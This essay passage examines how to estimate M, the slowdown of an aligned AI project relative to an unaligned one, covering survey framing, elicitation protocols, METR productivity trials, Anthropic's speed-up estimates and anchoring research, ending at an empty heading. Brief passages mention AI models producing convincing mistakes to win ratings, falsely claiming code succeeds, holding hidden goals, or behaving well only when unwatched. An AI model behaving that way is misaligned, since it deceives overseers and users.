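*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for alignment methods that also make AI more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it makes models less toxic. Every leading company has adopted it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because it also makes models much more useful. The post also attributes the gains in reasoning and safety of OpenAI's o1 to training that rewards each reasoning step, and reports that o1 did four times as well on a test of resistance to users' tricks.

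The post also cites a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals. The survey recorded researchers' opinions and did not measure how often a safety method speeds up development.

M can't fall below 1, no matter how much alignment improves a system, because the baseline team would use the same methods. One commenter made a similar point about human feedback. If a company told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the commenter expected the model to be at least as capable, which would mean that training against harm still reduces capability. Another pointed out that a method that improves a model is still a cost if the company could have bought a larger improvement with the same money.

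A third commenter distinguished two questions covered by the phrase "alignment tax": how much the average piece of alignment work adds to or takes from AI's usefulness, and how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if the safe version remained much harder to build. M corresponds to the second question. The post's authors agreed that gains from alignment research don't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI.

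A comparison of two real companies could still give a ratio below 1, because companies make mistakes. Suppose a careless company ignores human feedback and takes five years, while a careful one uses it and takes four. The ratio is 0.8, but only because the careless company took longer than it needed to.

Even the gains on today's assistants may not continue. Human feedback improves a model because people can usually tell which of two answers is better. When a model does work that people can't judge, they will reward answers that look good, and the model may learn to produce convincing mistakes. Its ratings would keep rising, so the training would still appear to improve it. Leike expected that people would need help from AI systems to evaluate such work, and the tools for doing this well were still in development when he wrote. The post itself said that human feedback probably wouldn't scale.

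These arguments don't prove that the gains will stop. If developers find a way to check work that humans can't check alone, that method could make models both safer and more capable, as human feedback did.

### What the baseline project would skip

If a useful product already needs alignment training, the baseline project is hard to define. A team with only a pretrained model, which rarely does what anyone asks, would never reach a capability like completing month-long software tasks. It is also hard to separate the later training into capability training and alignment training. Kaplan notes that the same reinforcement learning stage teaches a model to write code, solve science problems, and be helpful, honest and harmless. A company may therefore never have a version of the model that has all the skills but no alignment training.

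The choice of baseline can determine whether alignment appears to lower or raise performance. After safety training on SafeChain, the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 7 points lower than before, but 15.5 points higher than the original Qwen model. *SAVeR²* uses the first comparison, defining the safety tax as the drop from the reasoning model's score before safety training. The second comparison makes alignment look like an improvement, although most people would credit the gain to the reasoning training. The SafeChain version also gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original Qwen model.

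For M, the stated capability determines which alignment work the baseline team has to do. If the agent must follow instructions, both teams have to train it to do so. If its code must pass its tests, both teams have to stop it from claiming success when the code fails, at least where someone would notice. The baseline team can skip only work that doesn't help it reach the target, such as looking for hidden goals, preventing flattery that users enjoy, or gathering evidence that the agent will behave well when nobody is checking.

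As tests get better at catching bad behavior, more of this work moves into the baseline. Suppose the baseline project takes four years and the aligned project takes six, so M is 1.5, and one of the two extra years goes to making agents report their failures honestly. If customers then insist on honest reporting, the baseline project needs that year too. It now takes five years, while the aligned project still takes six, so M falls to 1.2. Two people who agree on all the engineering could therefore give different values for M if one counts honest reporting as capability and the other counts it as alignment.

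## Asking experts for the ratio

In the thread where Ofer posted the list of credences, Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Wei Dai asked whether that meant fine until AGI or until the end of the universe, whether it was only about misaligned AI, and whether humanity would be "fine" if it merely survived. To avoid such ambiguity, a survey about M needs to state the target capability, the safety standard, the budget and what happens in the outside world. Even then, the format of the question can change the answer by a factor of two.

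### Fixed multiples or fixed probabilities

Ofer's list fixes the multiples and gives a probability for each. A survey in this format might ask how likely the aligned project is to finish within 1.5, 2 or 10 times the baseline's time. A survey could instead fix the probabilities and ask for the multiple within which the project has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of finishing. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve in either format.

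Experts' answers seem to depend on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the number of years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The chance reached 50% after 34 years in the first group and after 17 in the second.

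The two wordings can look almost interchangeable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, prints both in questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly the same milestone: "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" and "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" Asking about fixed years had also produced later dates than asking about fixed probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

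If the same thing happens with ratios, experts will give higher values of M when asked about fixed multiples than when asked about fixed probabilities. This is only an analogy, and the effect could depend on which multiples the survey lists. It is probably safest to copy AI Impacts, give each format to a random half of the experts, and publish both results.

### Tasks or occupations

Changing the description of the milestone had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar gap,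 with corresponding figures of 45 years and 122 years.

Nobody knows why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through particular examples may have changed what people expected overall.

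This matters for M because there are two natural ways to introduce the question. An interviewer can ask for the ratio straight away, or can take experts through the inspection tools, approvals and tests that an aligned project needs, as Yudkowsky did, and then ask. The second way gives experts more to reason with, but it may also raise their answers, because it doesn't include a matching list of the delays that both projects share.

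Forecasts can also change a lot in a short time. The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Researchers would therefore need to repeat any survey of M with the same wording, or they could mistake a change in respondents' mood for a finding about M.

### One ratio or two durations

A ratio is an awkward thing to estimate, so it is tempting to ask how long each project would take and then divide. But this can give a different number, even for one expert who answers honestly. Suppose the expert considers three cases equally likely:

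| | Baseline project | Aligned project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is close | 2 years | 8 years | 4 |
| AGI is a moderate distance away | 5 years | 6 years | 1.2 |
| AGI is far away | 20 years | 22 years | 1.1 |
| Median of the column | 5 years | 8 years | 1.2 |

The median ratio is 1.2. Dividing the median durations gives 8/5, or 1.6, because it compares the aligned project from the first case with the baseline from the second.

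We also can't recover the right answer from the durations alone. If the aligned project took 6 years in the first case and 8 in the second, the expert would report the same durations overall, but the ratios would be 3, 1.6 and 1.1, and the median ratio would be 1.6. The survey has to ask for both durations within the same case, or for the ratio directly.

Averages have a similar problem. In the table, the mean ratio is 2.1, but the mean durations are 9 and 12 years, and their ratio is 1.33. The ratio of the means gives long projects more weight, which is reasonable for estimating the total expected delay. M describes a single project, so it is closer to the mean ratio. Researchers should state which figure they are reporting.

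### "Never", and answers that run off the scale

Some experts think the aligned project might never finish, and they can't express this properly in answer to a fixed-probability question. On Ofer's list, the chance of finishing within 100X is only 60%, so there may be no multiple at which it reaches 90%. A respondent in that position has to leave the box empty or make up an enormous number.

Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve by fitting a gamma distribution, then averaged the curves. Every gamma curve approaches 100%, which implies that the event will certainly happen if we wait long enough. That may be acceptable for a milestone in AI progress, but for M it would rule out the possibility that alignment is out of reach.

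A better approach is to ask separately for the chance of "never", and then ask about the multiples assuming the project finishes. If an expert gives a 30% chance of never, the overall median is the multiple at about the 71st percentile (0.5/0.7) of the second set of answers. If the chance of never is above 50%, the median is infinite and the survey should report it as infinite.

Pooling the answers of several experts raises the same difficulty. Suppose three experts have medians of 1.2, 2 and 46. The mean is 16.4, almost all of which comes from the third expert. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 4.8. Both means become infinite if any expert's median is infinite. The median of the three is 2, and would still be 2 if the third expert had said 3 or a million.

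Averaging the probabilities instead of the multiples avoids both faults. Here the third expert holds Ofer's views and the other two are invented:

| Chance of finishing within | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X | 80% | 30% | 4% | 38% |
| 2X | 90% | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| 10X | 99% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 100X | 100% | 90% | 60% | 83% |

The pooled median is a little over 2, with 17% of the probability above 100X or on "never". Pooling includes every expert's answer without letting any one of them dominate the result. A pooled mean would be useless for the same reason that a mean of Ofer's own list would be.

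### Procedures for a panel

Risk analysts have developed set procedures for elicitation, meaning getting probability estimates from people, and two of them could be adapted to M.

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, uses two rounds of private answers:

1. Each expert studies the question and the background material, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
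2. A facilitator stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level of confidence, such as 80%, and shows everyone the results without names.
3. The experts discuss why they differ. They share evidence and clear up anything that they had read in different ways, but they don't have to agree.
4. Everyone answers again in private, and the facilitator averages the second set of answers.

The third step would probably be the most useful for M, because so much of the disagreement is about definitions. The second step would need changing, because it can produce values below 1, which M can't take. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2, with 50% confidence in a range from 1.2 to 10. The usual method widens this to an 80% range by multiplying the distance on each side by 80/50, which gives 0.72 to 14.8. If the facilitator stretches the extra time (M − 1) on a logarithmic scale instead, the range becomes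 1.08 to about 35, which stays above 1.

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studied how to use expert judgement about risk, proposed weighting experts by their performance. In his method, experts first answer "seed" questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 95% chance of being too high. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

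The organisers then calculate the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. The score is about 0.6 if two correct answers fall below the expert's ranges and two fall above, and about 0.0001 if five fall on each side. To get the expert's weight, they multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts don't gain by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

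Good seed questions for M would be hard to find. Organisers would need results that nobody on the panel had seen. If they asked how much Anthropic's classifiers added to the cost of running Claude, for example, many of the best-qualified people would remember the figure. Skill at estimating the overhead of a filter also may not carry over to estimating how long a new theory of alignment would take.

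### How well people judge time ratios in their own work

There is good evidence that people can misjudge a time ratio even for work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

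| | Time with AI, as a multiple of time without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 0.61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 0.62 |
| Developers' forecast | 0.76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 0.80 |
| Measured result | 1.19 |

The developers' estimate afterwards was off by a factor of about 1.5, and the outside experts' forecasts by nearly 2. An error of a factor of 1.5 in M would be enough to make alignment that takes no extra time appear to take Yudkowsky's minimum. The developers' tasks, which averaged only two hours and which they had just done, should be much easier to judge than an imaginary project lasting years.

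This was one small trial with tools that are now old, so we can't use it to judge how much AI helps today. METR (2026) ran a second trial, beginning in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI seemed to cut the time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most.

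In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly to see whether better wording would help. The median worker said AI had made their tasks 3 times faster. METR also asked them in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Value rose less than speed because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken days by hand but adds little value.

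Answers were inconsistent even across the three questions about value. For two of these, METR asked how many months of work without AI would equal last month's output, and what fraction of that value respondents would have produced without AI. METR had designed the questions so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but there was still a meaningful gap. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

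*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a LessWrong post, attributes some of the confusion to people naturally asking themselves how long their current work would take without AI. The post guesses that for engineers at leading companies in April 2026, the answer was between 3 and 20 times as long. A better question is how much faster you would have to become to give up AI in exchange, and the post guesses 1.6 times as fast.

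Someone estimating M can make the same mistake in reverse. An engineer on an aligned project might go through this year's work, cross out everything done for alignment, and compare the totals. But a baseline team might have chosen different methods from the start, so the engineer could cross out far too little.

METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or researchers who study productivity, instead of asking people about themselves. Both suggestions would apply to M, although outside experts as well as developers made poor forecasts in the 2025 trial.

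### How METR judged Anthropic's speed-up

METR relied on much more than opinions when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though it accepted free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis.

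A progress multiplier is the current rate of improvement divided by an earlier one. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the year after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range widens to 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

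When METR included models from other companies, the multiplier fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. After considering everything they had seen, most of the team settled on about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

They had been comparing two periods that both happened, and needed a counterfactual only to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. Their figure of about 80% was a subjective guess. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without it, rather than twice, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. An estimate of M would depend entirely on counterfactual judgement, because nobody has records from a leading company that ignored alignment.

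Anthropic's redactions, which it told METR were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", affected both parts. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says METR couldn't discuss a wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up, or its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can dispute the benchmark estimate, but they have to take the 80% and the rest of the evidence for a doubling largely on trust.

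Small differences in the multiplier mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

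### Why faster engineering gives a smaller gain in progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. Both could be roughly right, because the rate at which AI improves depends on more than how fast engineers work.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked through an example using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model raises the 8 to the power of 0.5. Research also needs computing power, so Kwa then applied an exponent of 0.55 for labour. That figure comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and matches the one in Tadepalli's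 model.

| Stage | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Reported by Anthropic | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 8^0.5 | 2.83 |
| Speed of research and development | 2.83^0.55 | 1.77 |

The middle figure barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes. It is more sensitive to how many lines of code AI uses for the same job. If AI uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the increase in code, adjusted for this, is only 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of the model gives researchers a gain of about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. Some colleagues at METR disagreed with the approach.

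*My picture of the present in AI* goes one stage further and estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in engineering becomes a 1.15- to 1.2-fold gain in overall AI progress. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods account for only perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. The rest comes from training with more computing power and data.

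Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour would have to increase by roughly the square of that speed-up, so Cotra estimated that AI would have to speed up researchers by 4 to 9 times. This rises to perhaps 10 times as the easier ideas run out. Kwa's estimate for a doubling was only 3.5 times, mainly because he considered the speed of research alone, without the separate contribution from larger training runs.

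The same arithmetic applies when alignment slows people down. Suppose an expert says that safety rules would halve the speed of work. Using the exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, we get three different values of M, depending on what the expert had in mind:

| What alignment halves | Speed of progress | M |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, which is half of the researchers' work | 0.83 | 1.2 |
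| All of the researchers' work | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| The researchers' work and the computing power for experiments | 0.5 | 2 |

Researchers who answer from experience of their own work may give a ratio of 2 when the right answer is 1.2. A survey could reduce this error by asking separately about coding, other research and computing power, then combining the answers.

### Only one project gets built

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they never learn this about their estimates of M. A company builds its system either with or without the required standard of alignment, so at most one of the two durations becomes known.

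Scoring only that duration doesn't show which expert predicted the ratio better. Suppose one expert predicts 4 years for the baseline project and 6 for the aligned one, while another predicts 1 year and 6 years. Their values of M, the ratio, are 1.5 and 6. If the company builds an aligned system in six years, both experts get a perfect score.

One way around this is to measure M on projects small enough to run twice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that could be used here. METR randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave each person eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Everyone had the same task and an AI to work with, so nobody could hold back tasks they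 didn't want to do without AI.

To measure M, organisers could give forty engineers the same small model and the same computing budget. Half would train it to reach a set score on programming tasks as quickly as possible. The other half would have to reach the same score with an agent that also reported its failures honestly on hidden tests. M for this task would be the second group's median time divided by the first group's, which could still be calculated if a few people never finished. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its 2025 trial, employing all forty engineers for a 40-hour week would cost $240,000, plus computing power.

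Experts could forecast the result beforehand, which would supply the fresh seed questions Cooke's method needs. But we couldn't infer M for AGI from an M of 1.3 for a week's work. The engineers would use existing techniques, so the measurement would leave out the years of serial research that Soares worried about. It would also cover only weak systems, where Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low. Repeating the experiment as models improve would at least show whether the ratio was rising.

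In the thread with Wei Dai, Ofer suggested a different substitute, which was to ask researchers how likely it is that competitive aligned AIs will exist in ten years if there are no governance interventions. This question has a fixed date, which would be 2029 for Ofer's original proposal. The organisers would have to define "competitive", perhaps as an overhead of no more than 10%, and choose a test for "aligned" that experts would accept. They would also have to cancel the question if governments intervened, because the forecasts assume that they don't.

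A yes would mean that the cost of alignment had become small by that date, but it wouldn't show how many years the work had taken. A no would be harder to interpret. Wei Dai pointed out that when an approach to safety makes little progress, we can't easily tell whether the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, the people aren't good enough or they started too early. He expected that people inclined to optimism would probably stay optimistic until it was too late.

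## Anchoring and optimism in the answers

In a 2017 proposition, Yudkowsky asked readers whether an aligned project would take at least 50% longer. In anchoring experiments, people say whether a quantity is above or below some number, then estimate the quantity, and their estimates end up too close to that number. Anyone who votes on the proposition and then estimates M has gone through much the same procedure.

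Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the best-known of these experiments. They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

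### Why a number affects the answer

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number they are given and adjust it, but stop too soon. This can happen even when people supply the first number themselves. Some students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and others had the same numbers in reverse order. The median answer was 512 in the first group and 2,250 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

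*Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* (Langeborg and Eriksson, 2016) cites evidence that people adjust only from numbers they came up with themselves. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives three other explanations. A low number may bring quick and easy solutions to mind. People may take it as a hint from whoever asked the question, although this can't explain the result with the wheel. The number may also change how large other amounts seem, so that two hours sounds short after 300 hours and long after 15 minutes. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

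Both kinds of anchor could distort estimates of M. The natural way to answer is to start at 1X, the baseline project's own time, and add something for alignment. Someone who stops adding too soon will give too low an estimate. A published number, such as 100X, might instead make readers think of decades of failed theories, or assume that the person asking considers a hundredfold delay plausible.

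### Estimates of software projects

The closest evidence comes from software developers, who also estimate how long it will take to build something that doesn't exist yet. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) gave 23 people, mostly computer science graduate students, the documents for an imaginary project. The documents quoted a manager who admitted to having no experience with software. In some copies the manager guessed that the project would take 2 months, and in others 20 months.

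In Jørgensen (2008), *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, the anchor was a customer's belief about how many hours a system would take. The professionals had instructions to ignore it because the customer knew very little about the matter. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a similar experiment with more extreme numbers. The table gives averages for the first two experiments and medians for the third.

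| Experiment | Low anchor | Estimate | High anchor | Estimate | Estimate with no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda | 2 months | 6.8 months | 20 months | 17.4 months | 8.3 months |
| Jørgensen | 50 hours | 99 hours | 1,000 hours | 555 hours | 456 hours |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 4 hours | 60 hours | 800 hours | 300 hours | 160 hours |

An anchor could lower estimates even when it wasn't believable. In the third experiment, another group heard that the customer expected 40 hours, and their median estimate was 100 hours. The absurd figure of 4 hours lowered estimates even further.

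Experience didn't prevent anchoring either. Among Aranda's participants who had estimated real projects, the 2-month group still averaged 7.8 months and the 20-month group 17.8. Letting people give a range didn't help. The longest times that the 2-month group considered possible averaged 8.7 months, which is less than the 12.8-month average of the shortest times that the 20-month group considered possible.

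People also don't notice the effect. Most of Jørgensen's professionals said that the customer's number had not influenced them at all. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a similar result from a 2004 study by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, in which professionals denied the influence or said it was small.

A question can have this effect even with no manager or customer involved. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes several experiments that the psychologist Erik Løhre ran with a total of 381 professional developers. When Løhre asked whether a library system would take less than 10 hours, developers estimated 30 hours, compared with 60 in a group that saw no number. When he asked how likely another job was to take less than 1,000 hours, nearly everyone thought 1,000 hours would be enough, but they still estimated 160 hours, compared with 40 in the other group.

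The effect is weaker when people are doing real work. Jørgensen paid 46 companies about $1,500 each to estimate five projects. Half read that the client had a preliminary budget worth about 100 hours of work, with a warning that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the cost. Their median estimate was 724 hours, compared with 956 for the others. For another project, a three-week deadline lowered the median from 214 hours to 142, although a rushed project should, if anything, need more work. These reductions of 24% and 34% are far smaller than the fivefold differences in the seminars, but they are large enough to matter for a ratio that may be near 1.5.

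Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that large anchoring effects are especially easy to create when people are very uncertain. A developer estimating a library system can compare it with other systems, but nobody has built AGI with or without alignment, so anchors could shift an estimate of M more easily than an estimate for ordinary software.

### Anchors in the question about M

Before posting the credences on narrow IDA, Ofer sensibly suggested that readers write down their own. A reader who had already committed to 60% at 2X would notice being drawn towards Ofer's 5%. But this protected only the readers who followed the suggestion, and only against anchoring on the percentages.

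Readers had seen other anchors by then. Wei Dai had asked how "uncompetitive" aligned agents would be, which assumes that they would be. Ofer had predicted that unrestricted systems would outperform safe ones by a lot. Anyone who copied the list of multiples to fill in their own probabilities would also have seen that it went up to 100X. The list could also lower answers, since five of its eight multiples are 2X or less.

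Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that a printed list of multiples may also make people less overconfident, even if its range influences their answers. They asked one group for values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth, which means odds of 9 to 1. When they showed those values to a second group and asked for the odds, the median answer was only 3 to 1. These milder answers were closer to the truth. Events that the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while those that the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. By the same pattern, someone who would privately put 90% on finishing within 3X might write only 75% after seeing 3X on a list.

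Earlier questions can also act as anchors. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, divided 56 professionals from one company into two groups. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that the median estimate for a medium task was 195 hours among people who had just estimated a large task and 95 hours among those who had just estimated a small one. This is a problem for Cooke's method, in which experts answer seed questions first. If one of these is about the 24% overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, the experts may then give lower values of M.

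According to Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, a number can anchor an estimate that is in a different unit. The page with Yudkowsky's proposition mentions that NASA wrote nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. That figure is about money, but it could still raise a reader's estimate of time.

An estimated ratio can also depend on which project is used as the reference. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that one group of software professionals estimated, on average, that project A would take 78% as long as project B, while another group estimated that B would take 70% as long as A. Consistent answers would multiply to 1, but these multiply to 0.55, as though each group had underestimated the project it was asked about by 26%. With an error of that size, a true M of 1.5 would come out as 1.1 if we asked how long the aligned project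 takes relative to the baseline, and as 2.0 if we asked how long the baseline takes relative to the aligned project.

Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, found that software professionals gave much lower effort estimates when a question fixed the time and asked for the amount of work. In one experiment, people thought they could do about 20% of a project in 20 hours but only 50% in 100 hours, which implies total project times of 100 and 200 hours respectively. Asking how much of the aligned project a team could finish in the baseline's time uses the same format, so it may also produce low estimates.

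### Optimism about plans

People can underestimate how long a project will take even without seeing a misleading number first, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported in 1994 that 37 psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days, on average. They expected to take 27 days if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took about 56 days.

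Yudkowsky recalled a stronger result, in which students' best-case and average-case forecasts were indistinguishable and actual outcomes were slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. He wondered whether people who expect alignment to add little time are likewise describing a project in which every step goes as they imagine. He also argued that forecasters shouldn't need to hear about a particular delay before allowing for delays in general.

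This is a good reason to expect both projects to take longer than people say, but not, by itself, to raise M. If the baseline and the aligned project both take 64% longer than planned, as the theses did, the ratio between them stays the same. Optimism lowers an estimate of M only if it affects the aligned project more than the baseline.

There is some evidence that it would. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams of two or four people predicted the total working time, summed over all members, they would need to build a Lego model. Students at another university also predicted the teams' times. The students' predictions given here are calculated from how far each team overran them.

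| | Two-person team | Four-person team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside students' prediction | 25 minutes | 22 minutes | 0.9 |
| Builders' prediction | 23 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.3 |
| Actual time | 36 minutes | 53 minutes | 1.5 |

Everyone underestimated how long both teams would take to build the Lego model, and they underestimated more for the larger team, so their ratio of the larger team's time to the smaller team's was also too low. They had allowed too little time for coordination, and the outsiders thought more about the benefits of working together. An aligned project would also need extra coordination, because more people have to review and approve each change. But a Lego model takes less than an hour to build, so the size of the error may be different for an AI project.

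Tversky and Kahneman give another reason to expect more optimism about the aligned project. People overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. Suppose an aligned project has to pass seven safety reviews and has a 90% chance of passing each one at the first attempt. Its chance of passing all seven without a delay is 48%. A planner who thinks each review is almost certain to go well may allow no time for repeating any.

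Even if forecasters have no bias, low estimates will be too common among the projects that go ahead. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of ten painters bidding to paint a house. If their errors are random and the owner takes the lowest price, the winner will usually be someone who underestimated the job. Similarly, a company that underestimates M is more likely to commit to an aligned project than one that overestimates it.

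### Pessimism, and estimates that nobody publishes

Estimates of M could also be too high. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may find it easier to think of ways that alignment could fail than of ways that it could be quick. They may also want people to slow down, and a high M supports that. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that when people are penalized only for being too optimistic, they tend to exaggerate. Waiters, for example, overstate how long customers will have to wait for a table. Similarly, a safety researcher may look reckless for underestimating how long alignment will take but careful for overestimating it.

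None of this shows that pessimists inflate M, and no experiment has tested whether they do. A high estimate of the danger doesn't imply a high M. Someone might think that alignment adds only 10% to development time and still expect a catastrophe, because companies in a race won't accept even that delay.

Published estimates may also be a biased sample. Wei Dai had collected researchers' published estimates of the risk from AI and thought they all looked too optimistic. Ofer replied that very pessimistic estimates might be too far outside accepted opinion to publish, even among people who worry about AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published an estimate by Robert Wiblin, but Ofer wasn't sure it would have done so if Wiblin had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%.

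Ofer's own numbers nearly went unpublished because the first reply to Wei Dai had no room for them. Ofer cut an attempt at a quantitative answer that had become too long, and offered to supply it on request. People who think M is about 1.05 may not bother to publish their estimates, since they see no problem to write about. Suppose five researchers have medians of 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5 and 46. The middle value is 2. If the most pessimistic researcher doesn't publish, it falls to 1.75, and if the most optimistic doesn't, it rises to 3.5. A survey that invites everyone and keeps the answers anonymous would avoid most of this problem.

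### What reduces the errors

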